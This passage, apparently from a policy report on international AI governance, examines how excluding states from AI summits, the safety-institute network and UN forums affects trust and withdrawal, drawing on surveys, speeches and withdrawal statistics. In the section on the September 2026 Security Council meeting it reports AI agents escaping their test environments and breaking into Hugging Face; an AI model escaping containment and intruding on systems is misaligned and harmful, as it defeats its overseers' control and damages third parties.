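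The joint tests give some support to the argument for keeping membership small. Even with nine participants, the institutes had to refine their definitions of safety as they went along, and markers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same question again. More members would mean more people to train and more judgements to reconcile. Secrecy is a stronger reason, because a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains material that nobody should circulate among 193 governments. Canada's institute has argued for withholding such details while publishing as much as possible about methods.

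These reasons apply to running dangerous tests, but much less to deciding which harms and languages matter. Those decisions depend more on local knowledge, which the core group may lack. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law and the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some questions meant to test malicious use no longer did so. An institute in Hong Kong would have had a different set of valid questions. Kenya would struggle to meet most of the proposed criteria for the core group, but it contributed fraud tasks that richer members had not.

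A large membership doesn't always slow expert groups down. The UN's 40-member expert group produced its first report within about three months of its first meeting, although summarising research is easier to divide among members than testing is, and involves fewer secrets.

Adan, who is also one of the summit paper's thirty authors, and her colleagues now propose that each participant in a joint test should lead the testing for at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models. This would let Kenya decide what counts as a dangerous answer about mobile money without the network adding any members. The proposal would not help with Tigrinya, because neither Ethiopia nor Eritrea belongs to the network.

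## What exclusion does to trust

A government that did not help design a safety test still has to decide whether to rely on the result. If exclusion makes it less willing to do so, keeping others out hurts the agenda setter even when they all sign the agreement. The two-state illustration represented this resentment as *c* and used an invented value. Survey experiments, mostly of citizens, and governments' public statements give some idea of its real size.

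### Three meanings of trust

"Trust" can mean believing that a process is fair, expecting others to keep their word, or being willing to follow rules one dislikes. Suppose the safety institute network publishes a warning about the model behind the Kiswahili chatbot that the Tanzanian health ministry is considering. Tanzania is not a member of the network, so its officials may wonder whether the institutes chose sensible questions and took Kiswahili seriously. They may also doubt that anyone will tell them about the next problem. And they have to decide whether to give up a chatbot they wanted because of a standard they had no say in.

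Exclusion most directly affects whether governments believe a process is fair, but those left out don't always feel wronged. Few foreign ministries expect a place in the group that tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and those left out may accept a small group if it publishes its membership criteria.

Exclusion has a less direct effect on whether a government expects others to keep their word. A delegation excluded from the negotiations doesn't know what the participants promised each other, or which promises they meant seriously. But it can learn more from whether they kept earlier promises than it would have learned by attending, and states also break promises to governments that took part in the negotiations.

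A government that loses an argument over AI rules is probably more willing to follow them if the others listened and it could win next time. A government that never got a hearing has neither reason to accept the rules, although it may comply anyway because it needs the chips or the money. *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) argues that American, Chinese and UN-led models of AI governance now compete for states with little capacity, and that this makes choosing between them look like the only influence such states have. A government that joins one under those conditions may not trust it at all.

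### Experiments on international organisations

Political scientists usually study this subject under the name "legitimacy". Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, define legitimacy as the belief that an organisation exercises its authority appropriately, which is close to believing that its process is fair. To measure it, they asked people to rate their confidence in an organisation from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). The answers may also reflect whether people expect the organisation to keep its promises.

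In late 2016 the polling company YouGov put the questions to about 5,700 people: 1,586 Germans, 1,393 Americans, 1,384 South Africans and 1,358 Filipinos. A control group answered the question about confidence without reading anything first. The others first read a short description that credited the organisation with one good quality, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. Three of the six qualities concerned procedure and three concerned results, and about 820 people read each description. The experiment had three rounds, on the UN's handling of conflict (in effect the Security Council), the UN's handling of climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). People were assigned to groups at random, so a difference in confidence between a group and the control group can be attributed to the description.

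| Quality in the description | Type | Effect on confidence, all rounds | Organisations for which the effect was significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Results | 0.528 | IMF, Security Council |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.460 | IMF |
| Transparent decision-making | Procedure | 0.425 | IMF, Security Council |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Results | 0.383 | IMF |
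| Effective problem-solving | Results | 0.368 | IMF |
| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 | None |

All six descriptions raised confidence when the researchers combined the rounds, and those about procedure raised it about as much as those about results (0.38 points on average, against 0.43). But an equal say, the quality closest to inclusion, had the smallest effect, a quarter of a point. That is about half the gap in the control group between confidence in the Security Council and confidence in the IMF. An equal say also made no significant difference for any single organisation, although each round had fewer answers, so a small effect was easy to miss. The ranking of the six effects is less certain than the finding that each description raised confidence, because the tests compared each description with the control group and not with the other five.

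The real effect of exclusion may be larger than a quarter of a point. People tend to react more strongly to bad news than to good, and these respondents read only one favourable sentence. Some may not have believed it, since five members of the Security Council have a veto and IMF votes depend largely on the size of a country's economy. Just over half the respondents were Germans or Americans, whose countries have large voting shares at the IMF and would lose influence if every country had an equal say. Filipinos and South Africans, whose countries would gain influence, may have cared more about equality, but a four-country average can't show that.

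#### Fair procedure apart from good results

People might value a fair procedure for its own sake, or only because they expect it to produce better results. Dellmuth and colleagues described one quality at a time, so a respondent who read about an equal say could also have imagined better results. They acknowledge that qualities could work differently in combination, and that bad results, for instance, might cancel out the benefit of a democratic procedure.

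*Why it's not just about the outcome* (Democratic Audit, 2018) describes an experiment on local government that separated the effect of procedure from that of outcome. The researchers varied several features of an imaginary commission at once. Its members could be elected representatives, delegates from local governments or independent experts. It might publish everything or only its final decisions, and it might overspend its budget by more or less. Respondents knew about the overspending, so the researchers could account for its effect, and they found that people cared about democratic procedure whatever the outcome. This finding may not carry over to AI governance, because a commission managing a local project is very different from an AI summit, and a state that wants a seat is not quite in the position of a citizen who wants a vote.

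Dellmuth and colleagues also review two studies that are closer to international exclusion. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer found that people regard global environmental bodies as more legitimate when civil society takes part. Tana Johnson found that people regard organisations as less legitimate if major states such as the United States and Russia have a special say. Johnson's result is probably more relevant to AI forums, since smaller states mostly complain about the privileges of a few governments.

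#### The nearest experiment on AI

Nobody appears to have tested how people react when some countries are missing from an AI forum. The closest study is Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals differed in their aim (safety or innovation), in who was in charge (governments or companies), and in whether the rules were national or international.

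Emphasizing safety rather than innovation made the most difference, raising the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points. Choosing international rather than national rules raised it by only about 3 points. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference.

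The survey shows some public demand for international rules in three developing countries, but it does not show on whose terms people want them. An Indian who chose an international proposal may well have imagined India helping to write it. The findings are also slightly awkward for governments that say safety is a rich country's concern, because Brazilians, Indians and South Africans all preferred safety to innovation, though Indians only modestly. This doesn't contradict the governments that, before the Geneva meeting, ranked capacity-building first, because the survey did not offer capacity-building as a choice.

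### From citizens to governments

These experiments survey citizens, but governments decide whether to join a forum. Dellmuth and colleagues assume that most people have heard of the large international organisations but know little about how they work, and the public must know even less about who drafted an AI declaration. Diplomats know much more, have instructions from their capital, and can work out what their country would lose by refusing to join. Surveys of officials and other elites only partly solve this problem, because an official with little confidence in a forum may still advise the minister to join.

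Public opinion could matter more if politicians stirred it up. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* reports an experiment in which almost 10,000 residents of three countries read praise or criticism of five organisations. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed opinions more than the organisations' own messages did. Criticism of both procedure and results had an effect, and negative messages were more effective than positive ones. A minister who tells voters that foreigners wrote the AI rules may therefore turn them against a forum, and the forum would struggle to win them back with its own statements. But the public's distrust would then be a result of the government's position, so it could not explain that position.

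Governments can also come to distrust an organisation they helped to create. Dellmuth and colleagues note that many African governments accuse the International Criminal Court of double standards in its treatment of African and other leaders. African states were active in negotiating the court's statute, so their complaint is mainly about how the court applies its rules.

### What governments said in September 2026

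The General Assembly's annual debate is the best recent record of governments' own complaints. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired it, said at the close that 128 delegations had addressed AI, up from only five delegations four years earlier. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), 194 delegations spoke in all. Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) reports a preliminary figure of "more than 60%" of speakers from Rahman's spokesperson and a separate count of 122 countries.

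These figures are compatible, since Rahman's 128 delegations are 66% of the speakers and 122 would be 63%. About two-thirds is a safe summary. Observers such as the Holy See, which speak in the debate but are not UN members, may explain part of the difference. There are normally only about three of them, so the two counts probably also used different search terms or stopped at different times.

Rahman's comparison with other subjects is less reliable. He said more delegations had spoken on AI than on climate change and human rights, but his spokesperson said nearly three-quarters of participants had raised climate challenges, which would be more than 128. Rahman may have meant delegations that raised both climate change and human rights, or his staff may have searched for a narrower phrase.

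None of these figures counts complaints. The 128 presumably include Donald Trump, who said the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The rise from five delegations also began before ChatGPT existed, so it mostly reflects the growth of AI.

#### Norms from elsewhere, and pacing as gatekeeping

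The most direct complaints came at the Security Council on 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Governments had reason to act quickly because, in July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic used the meeting to urge governments to set international safety standards, while the United States opposed a global regulatory body.

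Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients" of standards and norms they had not adequately helped to shape, according to The Straits Times. Her country signed none of the four AI summit declarations, which supports her complaint about fairness.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said that his country took seriously the proposals for "pacing", or slowing, the development of frontier AI, but warned that a few countries or companies could use them to control access to the technology. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

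Exclusion is most likely to damage trust when a rule has both an honest and a selfish explanation and outsiders can't check which is right. Suppose the developer states agreed that nobody could train a model above a certain size until it had passed a safety test, and that only their own institutes could run the test. The rule might prevent a disaster, but it would also protect the companies that are already ahead. The governments that negotiated it would have seen the evidence on the risk and heard the arguments for the threshold, while a country outside the talks, such as Pakistan, would see only the rule and have to guess which purpose mattered more to the people who wrote it.

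Wagner and Dar complained of exclusion even though their countries both held elected seats on the Security Council at the time. A seat gave them an audience but no control over the rules that concerned them. Other forums or companies write most of those rules.

#### Different complaints

Other governments wanted different things. Mia Mottley of Barbados said every state should have had a chance to shape the rules for a technology that will affect them all, and South Africa asked for an African stake in the rules. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, feared that poor governance would leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models, and Argentina did not want governments to regulate in advance. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio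 Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel, so his complaint was more about exclusion by companies than by other states.

Nigeria objected to the emphasis on danger. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima said. Yet Nigeria had signed the declarations at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and the Bletchley declaration was mostly about frontier risk. Either its government changed its mind or it had signed a text it did not much like, which would be consistent with the model.

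Jahangir and Hendrix quote eleven governments from outside China and the Western AI powers. In these short extracts, only Barbados and South Africa ask to help write the rules. Others probably asked elsewhere, as the Congolese foreign minister did at the Council, but the selection suggests that exclusion from drafting was one complaint among several.

#### Grievance or bargaining position

A speech shows what a government wants others to hear. A foreign minister would complain about exclusion whether he felt cheated or only hoped for computing power or a larger fund. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, supported the proposed capacity-building fund in her speech to the General Assembly and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt. Her country mines most of the world's cobalt, so she was also reminding buyers of its supply. South Africa mentioned its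 minerals too.

Pakistan's consistency over fourteen months doesn't show whether its objections are sincere, since a government using them to bargain would repeat them too. Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* reports that in September 2025 its defence minister told the Security Council that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly". In November 2026 Ambassador Syed Haider Shah asked for all member states to take part in developing new technologies (Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026)). In the same speech, he warned against safety measures that block other countries' access, according to the Turkish report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*.

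It would be better evidence of distrust if a government turned down useful test results or training because it had no part in designing them. Such a refusal would be hard to dismiss as bargaining. In the September speeches, most of these governments asked for more involvement and more help, which is evidence against that kind of distrust.

### How strong the link is, and whether inclusion repairs it

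The evidence supports a modest link between exclusion and the belief that a process is unfair. Citizens give an organisation slightly more confidence when it offers an equal say, and several governments have complained in public about rules they did not help to write. There is much less evidence that exclusion makes governments doubt others' promises. It may plausibly also make them less willing to follow rules, but this is almost untested for AI because most AI forums have produced no binding rules. This suggests that *c* in the model is above zero and usually small, though nobody can convert a quarter of a point of public confidence into a government's reluctance to sign. It is likely to be larger for a rule on pacing, which could prevent a country from catching up, than for a declaration that imposes no burden.

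There is even less evidence on how trust is repaired. None of these experiments tested how people respond when their country is first excluded and then let in. Negative messages had a stronger effect than positive ones, which suggests that lost confidence is slow to return. But that finding comes from citizens who read a few sentences, and governments may be more forgiving when they get something they want.

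In the Security Council's AI debate of September 2025, developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind, according to Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Over the next year, India hosted a summit, the UN appointed a scientific panel with members from 37 countries, and 163 delegations went to Geneva. Developing countries still made much the same complaints in September 2026, though the comparison is rough. The low number of African signatures in New Delhi also suggests that a more welcoming host does not bring every country back, although the governments that did not sign may have had reasons unrelated to trust.

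It is too early to call inclusion a failure, particularly since the complaints have shifted to other forums. The Congolese prime minister endorsed the UN Dialogue the same week her foreign minister criticised norms made without developing countries. Barbados, which wanted every state to have a say, agreed to host the UN panel's second in-person meeting. Both governments seem to distinguish between forums that include them and forums that don't, as one would expect if inclusion does some good.

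In his closing remarks to the Assembly, Rahman said that trust must be earned, and that the ways to earn it include genuine representation, keeping commitments and matching words with deeds. Having a seat can improve a government's view of the process fairly quickly, but it doesn't show that others keep their word. The proposed Global Fund for AI will be a better test of that. In July, Annalena Baerbock called it "crystal clear" that the fund would be established (Dawn's *Don’t let AI shape humanity’s future*). If the fund still has no money when the delegations meet in New York in May 2027, governments that were present when the promise was made will have their own reason for distrust.

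## Does exclusion lead to withdrawal?

Governments that distrust a forum don't necessarily leave it. The Congolese and Pakistani ministers who complained about AI rules at the Security Council in September 2026 both held seats there. Still, a common warning about closed AI forums is that the states they leave out will eventually walk away. This can mean at least three things:

- The strong version is that exclusion leads to withdrawal, so that most states kept from agenda-setting will leave.
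- The weaker version is that exclusion makes withdrawal likelier, so that excluded states leave more often than similar states that have a say.
- The conditional version, which the two-state model suggests, is that an excluded state leaves only if it has a good outside option.

A list of excluded states that stayed would refute the claim that exclusion always leads to withdrawal. Testing the weaker claim, that exclusion makes withdrawal more likely, requires a comparison with states that were not excluded. Testing the conditional claim, that excluded states withdraw when they have good alternatives, requires excluded states both with and without such alternatives, and AI diplomacy has produced very few with them.

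### What counts as leaving

A state can't withdraw from a forum it never joined. The AI summits have no members, so even a government that has attended every one can't resign. It can decline to sign, stay away, send more junior representatives, or help found a rival organisation. Counting all of these as withdrawal would make withdrawal look common, even though a minister skipping one meeting is much less serious than a government leaving a treaty.

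The rank of a delegation is a particularly poor guide to whether a country will sign a summit declaration. The United States sent its vice president, JD Vance, to Paris and refused to sign. A year later it signed in New Delhi, where the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, led its delegation.

The clearest formal withdrawal from a body with a role in AI is the American departure from UNESCO, which takes effect on 31 December 2026. UNESCO wrote the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, but most of its work concerns education, science and culture, so the departure is weak evidence about AI. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that the United States had also left UNESCO in 2018. It returned in 2023, partly because it wanted a say in global standards and did not want China to gain influence in its absence.

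### What the statistics on withdrawal show

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas published the first systematic study of withdrawals from international organisations in 2019. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021), which reuses their data, reports that the study covered 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014 and pointed to geopolitics as the main driver. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have since extended their records to cover 1914 to 2022. The records now include 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions across 534 organisations and 198 countries, according to the political science website Good Authority.

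Countries withdrew from international organisations only three or four times a year worldwide, and about 2% of countries left an organisation in any one year. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild had more than 160,000 observations, each covering one country's membership of one organisation for one year, and roughly one in 860 ended in withdrawal. Threats to withdraw get a lot of attention, but withdrawals have not become more frequent recently. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats, and about half of the states that leave an organisation later return to it.

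#### Who leaves, and why

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe withdrawal as a last-ditch attempt to negotiate change, and they attribute about two-thirds of withdrawals to this motive. States are likelier to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of the other members, or when they are losing power. A declining state expects its bargaining position to get worse, so it has a reason to use it now, whereas a rising state can wait. The finding on preferences is the more secure of the two. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild also found it in the data for 1945 to 2014, but in their analysis a change in a state's power made no significant difference.

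Most withdrawals are isolated, but a powerful member's departure can prompt others to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight states followed by 2017: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia. It would be hard to call any of them excluded from international affairs generally. Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States are among the states that have left organisations most often. They also belong to many organisations, which gives them more chances to leave one, but their record does not fit well with the idea that mainly powerless states leave.

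A threat to leave also gives a state more leverage when the other members want it to stay. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs, and stayed. A similar threat from a small state such as Fiji would presumably have had little effect on postal rates.

#### Suspended states

Suspension is the most explicit form of exclusion, because the other members take away a state's right to vote or attend. Almost 80% of suspended countries return to the same organisation, but some leave, as the strong version would predict. After coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, African regional organisations suspended all three countries, which then withdrew from the Economic Community of West African States and formed their own alliance.

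That figure probably overstates how willing a government would be to wait outside an AI forum, because most suspension notices list the conditions for readmission, but nobody has told Nigeria what it would have to do to be invited to a G7 summit.

#### Has anyone tested lack of influence?

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild came closest to answering this question. They compared organisations in which a majority can make decisions that bind everyone, so that a dissatisfied member has no veto, with organisations in which it can't. With the other factors in their model held at their averages, a state was more than twice as likely to leave the first kind as the second. One of their examples is Britain, which left UNESCO in 1985 after most members had rejected its proposals for changing how the organisation raised and spent money.

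Being outvoted is not quite the same as exclusion, however. Britain had put its own reforms on UNESCO's agenda and lost. The voting rule is also the same for every member of an organisation, so the analysis mainly compares organisations with each other, rather than members with and without a say in the same organisation. The probability that doubled was very small to begin with.

They also conclude that majority voting makes democracies more likely to leave but has no clear effect on autocracies. This conclusion deserves less weight because their main model has no term that would let the effect differ between the two. In the model, majority voting multiplies every state's odds of leaving by the same factor, about 2.2. Democracies show a larger rise in probability mostly because they were more likely to leave to begin with.

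The governments that founded international organisations seem to have expected members without a veto to want a way out. The Loop reports that exit clauses appear in 41% of founding treaties that require unanimity, 57% of those that allow majority decisions with one vote per state, and 77% of those that give some states more votes than others. But an exit clause does not make withdrawal more likely. When the IMF was being designed, an adviser to the US State Department argued that the mere possibility of small countries leaving would restrain the large ones.

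*How negative institutional power moderates contestation* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck, 2024), a study of twelve disputes, gives some support to the conditional version. It argues that a dissatisfied state's response depends on whether it can block unwanted decisions from inside and whether it can escape them by leaving. *Decoding “America First”* (Duck of Minerva, 2025) applies this argument to the first Trump administration. The administration criticised NATO and the World Bank, where it had great influence, but stayed in both. It also stayed in the World Trade Organization while blocking its system for settling disputes. It left the UN Human Rights Council, where it could not stop decisions it disliked. For the same reason it announced that it would leave the World Health Organization, although the United States cancelled that withdrawal before it took effect. All twelve disputes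 involve powerful states, so the study provides little evidence about a smaller state that can neither block a decision nor escape its effects.

#### How far this carries over to AI

These data cover organisations with a founding treaty, at least three members and a secretariat. They leave out informal forums such as the G7, and would also leave out the AI summits and Pax Silica. Leaving a formal organisation can also hurt a country, since investors and other governments may take it as a sign that the country does not keep its commitments. Declining to sign a non-binding declaration on AI probably does it very little harm. Missing signatures should therefore be much more common than withdrawals, and each one should be weaker evidence of a government's dissatisfaction.

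### The AI record

The table lists selected cases in which a state's place in agenda-setting and its later response are both reasonably clear. It omits the many governments that never received an invitation and never commented on their exclusion.

| Forum | State | Excluded or included | Developer state? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Signed the declaration, but outside the testing group | No | All signed in Seoul and Paris; Kenya and Rwanda also signed in New Delhi |
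| Bletchley, 2023 | New Zealand | Not among the original signatories | No | Signed in Seoul, then added its name to the Bletchley Declaration |
| Bletchley, 2023 | India | Signed the declaration, but outside the testing group | Possibly in future | Co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next |
| Safety institute network, from 2024 | Kenya | Member, but led no joint test | No | Took on more work in each exercise |
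| Safety institute network, from 2024 | China | Not a member | Yes | Turned to other bodies, including one it founded |
| Paris, 2025 | United Kingdom | Included | Yes | Refused the main statement; signed two other agreements |
| Paris, 2025 | United States | Included | Yes | Refused the statement; signed the next one, in New Delhi |
| G20 summit, Johannesburg, 2025 | United States | Included, as a member | Yes | Stayed away and did not join the declaration |
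| New Delhi, 2026 | Nigeria | Influence on the text unclear | No | Did not sign, after signing at three summits |
| Pax Silica, 2026 | Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama | No part in writing the declaration | No | Signed |
| UN Dialogue, 2026 | 118 states outside seven earlier initiatives | Included, with a seat by right | Few, if any | At least 88 attended |
| UN Dialogue, 2026 | United States | Included, with a seat by right | Yes | Outside the meeting or at its edge |

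Of the 163 delegations in Geneva, at most 75 can have come from states that had taken part in any of the seven initiatives, so at least 88 came from the 118 that had taken part in none. (If the UN's count includes a few observers, such as the Holy See, the minimum is slightly lower.) So about three-quarters of the states least involved in AI diplomacy attended once they were included. Attending a meeting demands little compared with accepting an obligation, but these governments had clearly not given up on the subject.

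Kenya and Rwanda have the longest record of participation of any smaller African states. They have signed at all four summits, although they were outside the inner group at Bletchley and Seoul. Kenya also joined the safety institute network, and Rwanda co-chaired a working group for New Delhi. They may have kept coming because they were gaining influence. If so, exclusion that eases over time may have different effects from exclusion that doesn't.

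Of the countries in the table, Nigeria comes closest to being a smaller state that withdrew, but it is a doubtful case. It has more than 200 million people, so it is not small, although it has few resources for shaping AI rules. Its absence from the G7 summit at Évian can't explain its missing signature at New Delhi, because Évian came four months later. Its vice president later set out the country's position on AI at the General Assembly in September.

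### Two refusals in Paris

Britain and the United States had done as much as any government to create the summits and the safety institute network, but neither signed the main statement in Paris, apparently for nearly opposite reasons.

The British government told reporters that the declaration did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address hard questions about national security. Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the prime minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". A government source also denied that Britain was trying to please Washington. The government would have denied this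 even if it were true, but signing the other two agreements does suggest that Britain objected to this declaration and not to the summit.

The United States gave no official reasons, as the Law Gazette noted, so Vance's speech is the best guide. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, and he left the summit after speaking. *France’s AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that the United States disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. Britain apparently found the statement too weak, at least on security, while the United States thought it went too far.

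Britain and the United States both had access, but they could reasonably have felt that they had lost control of an agenda they used to set. Britain had built the first summit around the risks of frontier AI, yet only one paragraph of the Paris statement dealt with safety. American delegates had objected to passages that stayed in the text. This loss of influence was milder than what Senegal or Fiji experienced.

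Any loss of influence did not lead Britain to withdraw. By the end of 2025 it was coordinating the international network of AI safety institutes. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign the Paris declaration. But a country can be missing from the list of signatories without having refused to sign, so these cases are hard to interpret without knowing what each government said.

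### The United States at the UN and the G20

The United States has been more consistent in opposing UN governance of AI than in its conduct at the summits. At the Security Council on 24 September 2025, Kratsios rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The United States did not attend the UN's launch event for the Dialogue the next day, although Microsoft and Meta did. In a statement on military AI, it also told the UN that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive".

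In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that many international efforts to govern AI promoted burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also worried about Chinese influence over the bodies that write standards. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* adds that the administration doubts AI poses risks large enough to justify global rules, and that Kratsios called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation". The administration would rather spread American standards by exporting American technology. Few other governments have this option, since it depends on having technology that other countries want to buy.

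None of these complaints is about being excluded. As CSIS recounts, the United States endorsed the OECD principles in 2019, helped found GPAI in 2020, signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. It changed its position after a new administration took office.

The UN's voting rules probably affected how the United States expressed its opposition. It has one vote and no veto in the General Assembly, so it could not stop the appointments to the scientific panel. It can't leave the Assembly without leaving the UN, which would mean giving up its veto in the Security Council. Duck of Minerva predicted in January 2025 that where leaving a body would mean leaving the UN, the administration would disengage and stop its contributions. The administration's conduct towards the Dialogue has been close to the predicted disengagement.

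The United States did not attend the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 or join its declaration, which called for human-centred AI and more capacity-building. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* attributes the absence partly to concerns about South Africa as host and disagreements over the process. AI does not seem to have been the main cause, and the United States planned to make AI a focus when it hosted the G20 in 2026. The other members adopted the declaration anyway, so on this occasion even the largest AI-developing state could not block a text by staying away. Adopting it without the United States was fairly easy because it didn't oblige American companies to do anything.

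#### Why it signed in New Delhi

In New Delhi, Kratsios repeated the American rejection of global governance shortly before the expected release of a declaration that the United States then signed. An economist at Cairo University, writing in Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, sees no contradiction because, on this reading, the United States accepts voluntary coordination but refuses anything that could lead to binding rules from above.

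That can't be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement was not binding either. The bigger difference is that the New Delhi declaration dropped any mention of the UN, human rights and market concentration. The United States may also have refused to sign in Paris because its new administration, then three weeks old, wanted to distance itself from its predecessor. Either way, it was willing to sign a text that suited it. A State Department official was similarly selective in June 2026, opposing global AI standards but seeing value in coordination on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026).

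### How the three versions hold up

So far, exclusion has not generally led smaller states to withdraw from AI diplomacy. Most of the governments that had been left out came to Geneva, and the smaller states with the longest records at the summits mostly kept signing. The most prominent refusals came from very influential states. In the wider statistics, too, withdrawal is rare and most suspended states come back.

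The weaker claim, that exclusion makes governments less willing to join in later, is harder to dismiss. African states were the group most often missing from the seven early initiatives, and only 22% of them signed in New Delhi. In Latin America and the Caribbean, where most states had also been missing, 36% signed. In the rest of the UN's membership, where a smaller share of states had been left out, about 61% signed. Past exclusion may have made governments less willing to sign, but small budgets and understaffed foreign ministries could also have kept the same governments out both times. Three regional averages can't separate these explanations, and not signing is different from withdrawing.

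The lack of formal withdrawals from AI bodies is also little evidence against the weaker version. The safety institute network has had ten members for about two years, or about 20 years of membership in total. If members left at the usual rate for international organisations, the expected number of departures would be about 0.02, or about 0.2 if exclusion made them ten times as likely to leave. Even a large effect would be undetectable with so few members over so short a time. The summits provide little more evidence, because there have been only four in 27 months, each with a different agenda.

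The conditional version fits the record best, though partly because the record provides little test of it. It correctly implies that most smaller states would stay, since they have few alternatives. But they may have stayed because attending demanded little of them and they were curious, or because they expected their influence to grow. The British and American refusals show that states with good alternatives can refuse without losing much, but not that exclusion was the reason, and the American case suggests that a change of government can be enough. The best test would be an excluded state that could do well on its own, and China is the only clear one among the cases here.

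## When the excluded state builds AI itself

China, like Kenya and Rwanda, was outside the testing group at Bletchley and kept attending the AI summits. But it also published its own programme for governing AI and had founded its own organisation by July 2026.

### Why a developer state is different

A state that builds its own AI needs less from the states that exclude it than most governments do. Its companies keep building models whether or not its ministers sign a declaration, and they can find customers abroad. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes software developers' requests to many AI models. In a year, American models' share of the text it handled fell from around 70% to closer to 30%, while Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen filled the cheaper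 end of the market. OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most, and American companies still dominate the expensive end.

China is much less independent in chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, estimates that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in showing that American export controls work, but China's complaints about the controls suggest that they hurt it. China can therefore turn down a place at a summit much more easily than an offer of chips.

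Leaving out a state that develops AI also leaves the risks from its models uncovered. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Rules that bind only Western developers don't cover these models. An institute in London or Nairobi can download and test one without the developer's permission, but by then people who want to misuse it can download it too. Testing before release requires the developer's cooperation.

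The absence of one developer can also make the others less willing to accept limits. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing" frontier AI, The Brussels Times observed that a slowdown confined to American companies would put them at a disadvantage, while one that also bound China would preserve the American lead. The United States therefore has little reason to slow down without China, which has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind.

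A developer state can also offer its technology to others. The Chinese company DeepSeek charges $0.14 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its V4 Flash model, while OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) adds that Chinese companies often sell digital infrastructure at lower prices than Western ones, and that China has set up AI cooperation centres with Laos and with the BRICS group of emerging economies. A dissatisfied smaller state has nothing comparable to offer potential members of a rival organisation.

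### China's record from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Announced it and sent it to the UN |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Signed the declaration; outside the testing group |
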